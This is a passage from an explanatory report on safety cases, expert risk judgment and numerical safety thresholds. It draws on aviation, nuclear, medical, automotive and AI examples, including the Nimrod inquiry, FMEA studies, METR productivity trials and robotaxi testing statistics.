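They would keep rules alongside safety cases. For a system that could do great harm, they would combine evidence that it complies with rules, evidence of how it behaves, and a search for its weaknesses. Their advice comes from long experience with aircraft and nuclear plants, and they offer no trial showing that it makes AI systems safer. The advice does seem to help reviewers find gaps. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outsiders who checked a Google DeepMind safety case against similar standards found undefined terms and unresolved defeaters.

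### Expert opinion and numerical confidence

A safety case has to establish how safe the system is and how sure its writers are of that. A small doubt about the claimed accident rate can add more to the expected risk than the claimed rate itself. Suppose a company is 95 percent sure that its truck causes no more than one death in 100 million hours, but thinks that if it is wrong, the rate could be one in a million. The expected rate is then 0.95 × 1/100,000,000 + 0.05 × 1/1,000,000, or about one death in 17 million hours. That is about six times the claimed maximum, and most of it comes from the 5 percent doubt.

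Much of this confidence has to come from expert opinion. No test can show that a list of hazards is complete, so the team records what experts think and why. Reviewers can then challenge these opinions like any other evidence. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, tells its inspectors that expert judgment without enough rigor and challenge is a symptom of a poor safety case. One way to gather opinions is the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see the others' answers and reasons, and revise their own.

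In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used language models as the experts, which makes the estimates easier for others to reproduce. The estimates can still be wrong, especially if the models miss the same problems.

They then tried to combine the confidence in seven parts of an argument that an AI system couldn't help people carry out cyberattacks. All seven parts had to be true, so to be 95 percent confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3 percent confident in each part. Multiplying gives 0.993⁷ ≈ 95 percent, but this treats the parts as independent. A more cautious method, which doesn't require independence, adds up the doubts. Here it gives almost the same answer, because 7 × 0.7 percent is 4.9 percent. If experts were only 95 percent sure of each part, multiplying would give about 70 percent and adding the doubts 65 percent.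 Confidence would fall further in a complete safety case, which has far more than seven parts.

Arguments with a different structure may do better. If two separate arguments each gave 90 percent confidence in the same claim, and their failures were independent, both would fail only 1 percent of the time. Engineers can seldom show that the failures are independent, because both arguments often rest on the same wrong assumption.

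Other methods try to keep information that a single percentage loses. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, divide an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. A claim with 8 pieces of evidence for it and none against gets an expected probability of 90 percent, as does a claim with 89 for and 9 against. But the uncertainty is 20 percent for the first claim and 2 percent for the second. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler method, which is to report how many known defeaters the team has resolved, such as nine out of ten. This is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how serious the unresolved defeater is, and that defeater could lead to a death.

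Barrett and colleagues think that numbers help developers see which doubts matter most and when they have done enough work. They also found credible numbers hard to get, and expected much of the benefit to come from the discipline of trying to produce them. Bloomfield and Rushby use probabilities for parts of a case but argue that nobody can reduce confidence to one measurement, a view that *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats. The seven-part example supports this view. Its percentages help identify the weakest part of an argument, but they are too rough to treat the final figure as the probability that a system is safe.

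### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a British Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft without automatic fire suppression. The Nimrod's safety case should have identified this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who later became a judge, led the official inquiry. His 2009 report, *The Nimrod Review*, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a form to fill in. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the military had paid the original manufacturers several hundred thousand pounds to do the work. Nobody at the base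 that flew and maintained the Nimrods had taken part, and very few people there knew the document existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, although 40 percent of the risks had not been properly dealt with, including the one that later destroyed the aircraft.

Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. They were long and obscure, and they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether teams had followed the process, but not whether the argument was any good. He concluded that such documents had become dangerous because they reassured people who should have been worried. Cullen had heard a similar complaint in his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash, where one witness said that railway auditors chased paper trails instead of checking what was happening on the ground.

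Nancy Leveson argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) that asking engineers to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, even when they work carefully. They will look for supporting evidence and find plenty for almost any system. A regulator who reads the finished argument follows the same line of thought and may overlook the same hazards. Leveson would have engineers try to show how the system could be unsafe. She also points to industries, such as American civil aviation, that became very safe mainly through prescribed methods and design requirements.

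The Nimrod safety case fits her account well, since its authors began by believing the aircraft was safe and found what they expected. Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the military write them itself with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. In a statement that December, he noted that the government had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

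Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject some objections for resting on false premises, such as the idea that teams write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they take confirmation bias seriously. In *The Next Accident Awaits*, a mailing-list discussion among safety specialists, Peter Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft don't suffer from the same bias, since they also assess evidence that a manufacturer has prepared. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, on the same list, another specialist described companies that present the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems, and reported seeing no systematic bias in safety-case assessments. That report reflects one person's experience, and people are poor at noticing a bias they share.

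Neither side has a comparison of accident rates in similar industries with and without safety cases, which would settle the matter. Habli and colleagues observe that most other safety activities also lack good evidence that they work. Leveson's alternative, prescribed methods, is harder to apply to learned components because such methods work best when long experience has shown which ones prevent accidents. A developer can adopt the most useful part of her criticism without abandoning safety cases, by paying someone to argue that the system is unsafe and giving that person the same data as the people who wrote the safety case.

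### Whether reviewers find the flaws

Writing down the reasons for a judgment protects people only if someone notices when the reasons are bad. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three industrial safety cases and found significant numbers of logical fallacies. The same kinds of mistake recurred, which suggests that reviewers could learn to look for them. But a study of real safety cases can't show what share of the flaws its reviewers missed, because nobody knows how many there were.

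Researchers could find out by planting known flaws in safety cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. Such experiments seem to be rare or nonexistent. The nearest recent evidence comes from medical software. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) planted flaws in models that predict how patients will fare, and had an AI auditor look for them using only the models' answers. Eight of the flaws reversed the effect of a risk factor, so that something dangerous appeared protective or the other way around. The auditor found seven of these in all three attempts and missed the eighth every time, although a fixed audit script found all eight. The missed flaw changed the predictions for 18 percent of patients. Flaws in an argument are probably harder to find, since a script can't check whether a hazard is missing.

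*LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes how human reviewers of safety cases may have to dig the argument out of a mass of documents and end up commenting mainly on its presentation. The paper also reports a test in which four language models reviewed safety cases. The models were helpful, but they sometimes invented problems or gave advice too general to use. They are now well behind the best available models, so the result is weak evidence of what AI reviewers can do today.

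### Where rules require a safety case

Some established industries already require safety cases. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, lists the railway standard EN 50129 and the car standard ISO 26262 among the documents that require one, and notes that medical device makers increasingly need one for certification. Operators of British nuclear sites must also have them. In June 2026 their regulator, ONR, replaced two guides for inspectors with a single shorter one to remove what it called unnecessary complexity, duplication and detail (*Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026). The new guide reproduces Haddon-Cave's list of shortcomings and adds ONR's first expectations for AI, on transparency and safety assurance.

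For driverless vehicles, UL 4600 is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes it binding. In 2025, a United Nations working party was drafting a global regulation on automated driving that would require manufacturers to submit a safety case, and California proposed requiring one from companies seeking permits.

General AI laws require related documents under other names. The European Union's AI Act requires risk management and technical documentation for high-risk systems. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a safety case. Developers who sign it write their own criteria for acceptable risk and must explain to regulators why they consider a model's most serious risks acceptable.

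## How accurate and consistent expert safety judgments are

The three views disagree first about how good expert judgment is. Davis would rely on a trained engineer where reasons conflict, and a safety case needs reviewers who can spot a bad argument. If experts often misjudge risk, or give different answers to the same question, we have more reason to bind them with rules. Psychologists have studied expert judgment since the 1950s, mostly outside engineering. More recently, safety researchers have begun to check how well people find and rate hazards.

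### Formulas against clinicians

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians, who formed an opinion from test scores and records, with simple statistical formulas for predicting outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had (Kahneman and Klein, 2009, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*). *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) also counts discussion at a case conference as clinical judgment, so the comparison includes committees of experts.

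*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a much larger review published in 2000 by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined 136 studies of human health and behavior. Formulas did better in 63 studies, experts did better in 8, and there was little difference in the other 65. On average, the formulas were about 10 percent more accurate.

In a 1970 experiment, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using the profiles of 861 patients whose diagnosis was already known. For each clinician, he then built a formula that imitated the clinician's answers. On new cases, the formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. The formula contained no medical knowledge beyond what it copied from the clinician, but it always gave the same answer for the same scores. According to Kahneman and Klein, the only plausible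 explanation is that people's judgments vary enough from one occasion to the next to make them substantially less accurate.

It would still be hard to build a reliable formula for how often an automated truck will kill someone. Kahneman and Klein list what a formula needs: the right variables, an outcome that people can measure reliably, many similar cases, enough benefit to justify the cost, and stable conditions. The benefit would certainly be large enough for a truck, but the other requirements are hard to meet. Engineers can't be sure they have listed the right variables, fatal crashes are too rare to fit a formula to, and each software update changes the truck. The ISO 26262 table combines ratings mechanically, but there seems to be no published test of whether its levels predict which hazards kill people.

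Goldberg's result may carry over more easily, because a formula that imitates an expert needs only the expert's past ratings, which companies have. A carmaker could fit one to its engineers' hazard ratings and review any new rating that differs from the formula's. This would catch some careless inconsistency, but the formula would also copy any mistake the engineers consistently make.

### When intuition deserves trust

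Kahneman and Klein came to expert judgment with opposite experiences. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he could tell how each would do, but results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value. Klein studied fire commanders, who made good decisions under great time pressure. They usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if they saw no problem.

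Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but found that they mostly agreed. They describe skilled intuition as recognition, in which something about a situation reminds the expert of a pattern learned earlier. They consider it reliable only when the environment is regular enough to offer cues to what will happen next, and the expert has had a good chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some can recognize a dangerous infection before blood tests detect it. Long-term political forecasters do not meet them, and in a 15-year study by Philip Tetlock, such experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

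Confidence doesn't help to tell the two apart, since a wrong intuition can feel as certain as a right one. Kahneman and Klein recommend looking at the task and at the person's chance to learn it. Different parts of safety engineering come out very differently on this test:

| Judgment about an automated truck | Is the environment regular? | When does feedback arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it can stop in time on a wet road | Yes, mostly physics | Within seconds, on a test track |
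| Whether its detector misses more people at night | Fairly, if the test images resemble real roads | Within days, from tests |
| Whether the list of hazards is complete | Only partly | When something unlisted happens |
| Whether it kills fewer than one person in 100 million hours | Only partly, since traffic and software change | After years, or never |

The last row is the worst case. Suppose an engineer believes the truck meets the limit, but its true death rate is ten times the limit, or one death in 10 million hours. A test fleet of 50 trucks, each driving ten hours a day, covers about 182,500 hours a year, so it would run for 55 years on average before killing anyone.

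Feedback can also mislead experts. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments where people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Their example is an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling their tongues, but because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he was giving them the disease. Engineers can be misled in a milder way by a dangerous design that hasn't yet failed. At NASA, the damaged O-rings looked more acceptable each time a shuttle returned safely.

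Many professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and unskilled at others, and neither they nor their colleagues can easily tell which are which. An engineer may judge brakes very well but have little idea how often drivers cut in. Kahneman and Klein report that Klein found engineers less prone to overconfidence than many other experts. A structural engineer, for example, will usually refuse to answer a chemical engineering question. But knowing which specialist to call is easier than knowing how far to trust one's own estimate of a very small probability, for which there may be no specialist.

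### What experts know about risk

In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, the safety researchers Rae and Alexander (2017) reviewed evidence on whether experts can estimate the risk of major accidents. They considered three advantages an expert might have: information others lack, an understanding of causes, and a general talent for forecasting.

Knowing more about a subject improves people's judgments less than one might expect. In one experiment, insurance underwriters judged death rates, a subject they dealt with at work, only slightly better than members of the public did. When nobody yet knows the answer, experts are no more accurate than other people but give narrower ranges, so they are worse calibrated. About nine in ten of the ranges that a well-calibrated person is 90 percent sure of contain the true value. Practice questions with feedback can improve calibration, but practice on questions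 with known answers may not help with accidents that have never happened.

Some people seem to have a talent for forecasting, and researchers have identified them in competitions to predict news events. Rae and Alexander point out that such people can be identified only from a track record, and nobody can build a track record of predicting accidents that happen once in decades. They also accept that good general knowledge of politics may explain much of the success in those competitions.

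An understanding of causes is the most promising of the three. Experts can predict how a fire will spread or whether a loaded beam will hold because a few physical laws govern the result. Their advantage shrinks as more kinds of cause are involved and it becomes less clear which to leave out. An engineer can say with some authority that cold stiffens a rubber seal, but has much less basis for saying that a shuttle will be lost once in 100,000 flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the Challenger accident, complained that at NASA engineering judgment "just means they're going to make up numbers". He did trust engineering analysis, and Rae and Alexander make a similar distinction.

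Rae and Alexander also argue that expert estimates of very low failure rates aren't really measurements. Even the lowest integrity level for safety functions sets a target that they consider too strict for anyone to demonstrate. An expert who says that a system meets the target is in practice endorsing its design and how engineers built it. That endorsement can be useful, but a manager who reads it as a measured failure rate will trust it too much. Rae and Alexander want experts to spend more effort describing the causes of risk and the quality of the evidence, and less on producing figures.

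Their paper is a review, and most of the experiments it covers had nothing to do with safety engineering. They also admit that expert accuracy is very hard to study. None of eight earlier comparisons between experts and the public measured whether the experts' risk estimates were correct. The evidence gives good reason to doubt experts' figures for rare accidents, but it doesn't show how far off those figures usually are.

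### Bias and inconsistency

Experts can be wrong in two ways that need different remedies. Bias is an error in the same direction each time, and inconsistency is scatter among judgments that ought to agree. Suppose a detector really misses 10 of every 1,000 pedestrians at night, and two teams of four engineers estimate the rate before testing it:

| | Estimates per 1,000 | Average | Bias | Typical error of one engineer |
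|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 5 too low | 5 |
| Team B | 2, 6, 14, 18 | 10 | None | 6 |

Team A is consistent but biased, while Team B is unbiased but inconsistent. Statisticians combine bias and inconsistency by averaging the squared errors. This average equals the square of the bias plus the variance, a measure of scatter. It is 25 + 0.5 = 25.5 for Team A and 0 + 40 = 40 for Team B, so a manager who asks one engineer at random would do slightly better with Team A.

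If the manager asks everyone and takes the average, Team B's answer is exactly right and Team A's is still off by 5. Averaging works when the estimates fall on both sides of the truth, because the errors partly cancel. When they all fall on one side, the average is as wrong as a typical estimate. Rae and Alexander conclude that a simple average is nearly always better than picking one expert, and found no evidence that more elaborate ways of combining opinions improve accident forecasts.

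In practice the manager doesn't know the true rate. The agreement among Team A's engineers may only mean that they have all made the same mistake, though most people would trust them over Team B's engineers, who disagree. Team B's disagreement at least gives the manager a reason to be careful. Shared definitions and fixed rules can reduce scatter, but reducing bias takes something from outside the group, such as test data or a person whose job is to argue the opposite. Klein's "premortem" is a quick way to get opposing arguments. Before a project goes ahead, the team imagines that it has ended in disaster, and each member takes two minutes to write down why.

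### Whether analysts agree on ratings

Many of the studies of consistency come from hospitals, where staff use failure mode and effects analysis, a method common in aerospace and carmaking. A team lists the ways each step of a process could go wrong, scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first.

Experts who score the same risks separately can disagree widely. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (2021), staff at a British radiotherapy center individually scored 34 possible failures in treating lung cancer. For 17 of them, the scores on at least one scale differed by more than 5 points. The staff then met and agreed on scores, dropping two of the failures and adding four.

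Some disagreement between experts reflects real differences between their workplaces. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* (2021) compares how two hospitals rated the same radiation treatment. A corrupted spreadsheet for calculating treatment time ranked first at one hospital and 15th at the other. Both rankings could have been right, because the second hospital double-checked its manual calculations and measured the dose in every patient, which made its staff more likely to catch the error.

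Vague wording also causes disagreement, and it is easier to fix. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* (2026), physicists from several institutions initially gave varying scores because they understood the failures differently. Their scores moved closer together after they rewrote each failure as a concrete scenario.

Researchers often don't preserve evidence of how much experts disagreed. In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* (2026), two physicists scored possible failures independently, but the team then discussed their differences until everyone agreed and kept no formal record of them. The final scores therefore don't show how far apart the physicists were at first. Studies also use different scales and definitions, and *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025) warns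 against analyzing their scores together.

Carmakers have similar problems with ISO 26262. A company often analyzes each electronic system separately, so the same function can end up with different integrity levels in different documents, according to *Unique methodology to cluster and reuse the "Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment"* (2026). Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues note in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2017) that ratings vary between experts and when the same expert rates a hazard again. They wrote rules for setting the severity and controllability ratings and tested them in a workshop with functional safety experts from several countries. The ratings varied less with the rules, but the experts still relied on their own interpretations wherever a rule was incomplete or unclear.

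Khastgir and colleagues also note that carmakers have a constant incentive to rate hazards low, because a higher integrity level makes a system more expensive to develop. Rules that make everyone agree won't correct this bias if the people who write them face the same incentive. A second team could check the first team's assumptions, but the researchers think the car industry lacks the time and staff for it.

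The best results come from studies where the raters had a lot of help. Wu and colleagues reported 90 percent agreement, but their engineers were reviewing ratings from earlier workshops, and seeing the same rating may have drawn them toward the same answer. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a system that lets AI agents make payments, is a stronger test. After practicing on two examples, eight people scored threats on 21 factors, and the researchers calculated severity from their scores. In 111 of 120 ratings, the severity fell in the same band as the original analyst's. This shows that people can apply a detailed scheme consistently, but not that the original analyst was right. The raters also worked from someone else's list of threats.

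### Whether analysts find the same hazards

Finding hazards matters more than rating them, because analysts can't rate a hazard they haven't found. Researchers could test how well teams find hazards by having several teams analyze the same system separately and comparing their lists, but they seldom do. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes this test but leaves it for others to carry out. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) still calls for studies of how the number and mix of analysts affect what they find.

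Two lists can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or two thirds. If its 20 hazards are also two thirds of all hazards, there are 30 in total. The teams found 25 between them, so they missed about 5. This calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Real teams tend to overlook the same difficult hazards, so the number missed is probably higher.

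The most informative of these studies, *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), compared predictions with real incidents. Two teams, with 14 people in all, from two English teaching hospitals analyzed how their hospitals prescribed, gave and monitored the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, and listed what could go wrong. The researchers then looked at 22 incidents with these drugs that staff had reported over three years. Thirteen were of a type the teams had listed. Of the other nine, two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body and seven were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed.

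The teams were also much more pessimistic than the staff who reported incidents. The teams mostly rated severity between 5 and 7 out of 10, whereas the staff recorded minor harm or none. The teams expected most failures at least once a month, and the staff expected most of them about once a year. The teams could still be right, because staff don't report everything and the teams were scoring what could happen rather than what did. Shebl and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between the two sets of scores. But the correlation for likelihood was fairly high, at 0.77, and there may have been too few types of failure to distinguish it from chance.

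Overlooking the missed doses is harder to excuse, because the incidents were already in the hospitals' own database when the teams met. Experienced staff worked from memory and overlooked a common problem. A simple rule to check past incidents first would probably have helped them, though a team designing a new kind of vehicle has far fewer past incidents to check.

### What developers believed about their own speed

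Software developers seem to meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions better than people who estimate rare accidents, since they finish tasks in hours and soon see whether the code works. Yet they can badly misjudge their own work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. They recruited 16 developers, who had worked on their software projects for five years on average and who supplied 246 real tasks. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task.

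| Source | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

After finishing the work, the developers were still wrong by 39 percentage points, probably because they knew how long a task had taken with AI but not how long it would have taken without it. Safety engineers have the same problem with a new safeguard. They can see that the truck hasn't crashed, but not whether it would have crashed without the safeguard. All three groups' average forecasts in the trial were also wrong in the same direction, so combining them wouldn't have removed the shared bias.

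The measured slowdown is out of date because it concerns tools from early 2025. In a follow-up that began that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18 percent for developers from the first trial and by 4 percent for new recruits. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of them held back some tasks to avoid doing them unaided. Epoch AI examined 7,524 changes to OpenAI's public Codex software from April 2025 to June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, contributors produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI, according to estimates by AI models.

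Self-reports remain hard to trust even though the tools are better. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gains in the value of their work were smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times. Seven people gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain in value. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. If so, evidence of past errors can make people more cautious, though METR acknowledges that its staff may have overcorrected.

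A biased forecast can still contain useful information. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the follow-up and estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers apparently had some idea of where AI would help most. Engineers may likewise be better at ranking hazards than at estimating the probability of each one. The correlation of 0.77 in the hospital study is weak evidence for this.

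### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could measure both bias and inconsistency by having many teams analyze the same systems, if the researchers knew how those systems later failed and the teams did not. They might choose ten products with several years of reliable incident records, such as warehouse robots or driver-assistance features. Thirty teams of engineers would receive the pre-launch design documents with the names removed. Each team would list the hazards and estimate how often each failure would occur, giving a range it was 90 percent sure contained the true rate. Some months later, the teams would rate a few of the same hazards again.

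The incident records would show what share of the real failures each team had foreseen, whether its estimates were too high or too low, and how many of its ranges contained the true figure. Comparing each team's ratings with the other teams' ratings, and with its own earlier ones, would show how consistent the judgments were.

The same study could compare the three views if researchers assigned the teams at random. Ten teams would use their own judgment, ten would follow a detailed set of rules, and ten would write a safety case and revise it after another group had attacked it. If the rules made teams agree more without making them more accurate, supporters of fixed rules would have to explain why the agreement mattered. If teams using their own judgment foresaw more of the real failures, that result would support Davis's argument, which currently lacks such evidence.

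Such a study would have to rely mostly on fairly common failures, such as a robot dropping a load, because there would be too few deaths to analyze. Engineers who predicted common failures well might still be poor at predicting a fatal crash. Researchers could partly check this by including a few systems that later had a serious accident and counting how many teams had listed the cause.

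## Whether a safety threshold can be set and verified without judgment

Experts are poor at estimating how often rare accidents will happen, so a regulator might prefer to set a maximum failure rate in advance and measure whether each system meets it. This would take judgment out of the decision only if people could choose the maximum without weighing one value against another, and if engineers could measure a system's failure rate accurately enough to tell whether it is under the maximum.

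### Where the numbers come from

Civil aviation has the best-known threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite US guidance from 1988, under which a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Regulators reached this figure in three steps:

1. Accident records showed about one serious accident in every million flight hours.
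2. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse.
3. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 different failures that could each cause a catastrophe. Dividing the allowance equally among them gives one in a billion hours for each.

The accident rate came from data, but regulators chose to require new aircraft to be at least as safe as earlier ones. European regulators acknowledge that the figure of 100 is an arbitrary assumption.

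The resulting limit is strict but not absurd. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that only just met the limit would have about a 10 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The fleet would fly about 100 million hours in that time, or about nine hours a day per aircraft. If all 100 possible failures only just met the limit, the fleet would have about ten catastrophes on average.

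British regulators leave more of the decision to judgment. They require many operators to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and often apply this test between two fixed limits. For a nuclear plant, they treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

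Suppose a plant exposes each of 1,000 people to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death per year. Over 30 years it would kill 0.3 people on average, so a safeguard that halves the risk would save 0.15 lives. If the operator values a life at £2 million, the safeguard is worth £300,000. The operator should clearly install it if it costs £250,000 and can clearly refuse if it costs £30 million. If it costs £1 million, the cost is a little over three times the benefit, and no calculation shows whether that is grossly disproportionate. Critics of the principle call it vague for this reason.

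French railway engineers instead compare a new transport system with the one it replaces and require it to be at least as good overall. A higher risk of one kind of accident can therefore be offset by a lower risk of another, so someone has to decide which trade-offs are fair. The test is also stricter when the old system is safer. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a moderately reliable surgical robot might pass easily, because human surgeons make quite a lot of mistakes. Passing would be much harder for a new signaling system on a metro that is already very safe.

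Numerical safety limits differ widely between industries and countries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues found acceptable yearly probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Some of this 100,000-fold range reflects differences between the activities being regulated, such as tunnels and chemical shipments, but few regulators seem to have worked out their limits from costs and benefits, and most appear to have copied them from other industries.

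### Which human driver to compare with

Robotaxi companies usually compare their cars with human drivers, but the result depends heavily on which drivers they choose. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, puts the US death rate in 2013 at 1.09 per 100 million miles. The rate was 1.73 in 1994, so a car that beat human drivers in one decade might not in the next. Alcohol played a part in 41 percent of fatal crashes, and leaving those out gives a rough death rate for sober drivers.

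Take an invented robotaxi that causes 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles:

| Human comparison | Deaths per 100 million miles | The robotaxi's death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver, 1994 | 1.73 | 54% lower |
| Average driver, 2013 | 1.09 | 27% lower |
| Sober driver, 2013 | about 0.64 | 24% higher |
| Careful and competent driver | No agreed figure | Unknown |

The sober figure is probably too low, because some of the crashes involving alcohol would have happened anyway. But whether this car counts as safer can clearly depend on which drivers it is compared with. It would save lives if robotaxis replaced a typical mix of drivers, including drunk ones, but a passenger would be safer with a sober taxi driver.

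The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than average driving. British courts use a similar phrase to decide whether someone drove carelessly or dangerously. They apply it to one driver on one occasion, so they have never had to work out how many people such drivers kill per mile. A regulator who wanted a rate would have to decide which crashes to exclude. Crashes caused by drunk driving are easy to exclude, but careful drivers also get tired or glance away for a second, and every exclusion makes the limit stricter.

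Waymo, which runs a large US robotaxi service, relies less on crash rates by comparing its software with a simulated driver who is never impaired and always watches the danger. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes this comparison, which the company uses for situations where another road user causes the conflict. Engineers still have to decide how quickly an attentive person would react.

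### How much testing a threshold needs

Even a threshold that everyone accepted would be of little use if engineers couldn't tell whether a system met it. Suppose a system fails at random at a steady rate of *r* per hour. The probability that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*rT*). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below *r*, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system failing at rate *r* would complete it only 5 percent of the time:

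e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *T* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

The same formula works for miles. With 100 vehicles running day and night, and the cars averaging 25 mph, it gives these results:

| Threshold | Testing without a failure | Time with 100 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 2 months |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years |
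| 1 catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion hours | about 3,400 years |

These are minimum figures. If one person dies during the test, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and a second death raises it to about 580 million. The calculation also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same, so a software update weakens the evidence from earlier miles.

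Showing that a car is slightly safer than people takes far longer. If its true death rate were 20 percent below the human rate, it would kill about 43 people over 5 billion miles, while human drivers would kill 54. A count of 43 can easily vary by six or seven through chance, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough for 95 percent confidence. A test of that length would reach this confidence only about half the time. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an 80 percent chance of reaching it would require 11 billion miles, which would take their fleet of 100 cars about 500 years.

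Injuries are much more common than deaths, so engineers need fewer miles of driving to measure their rate. Detecting a 20 percent reduction in reported injuries would take 161 million miles, and Waymo has already driven more than that. A company can therefore have good statistics on injuries while its claims about deaths remain uncertain.

### Why testing cannot support the strictest claims

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, examines possible ways around this limit. One is to fix each fault as testing reveals it and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs and a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. For one program, the trend suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 faults. Finding the last would take about 340,000 years, because the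 faults that remain late in testing very rarely cause failures.

Redundancy looks more promising. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, each version fails once in a million runs, and the computer follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, at least two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is about one failure in 90 million hours. Engineers would only need to test each version enough to show that it fails no more than once in a million runs.

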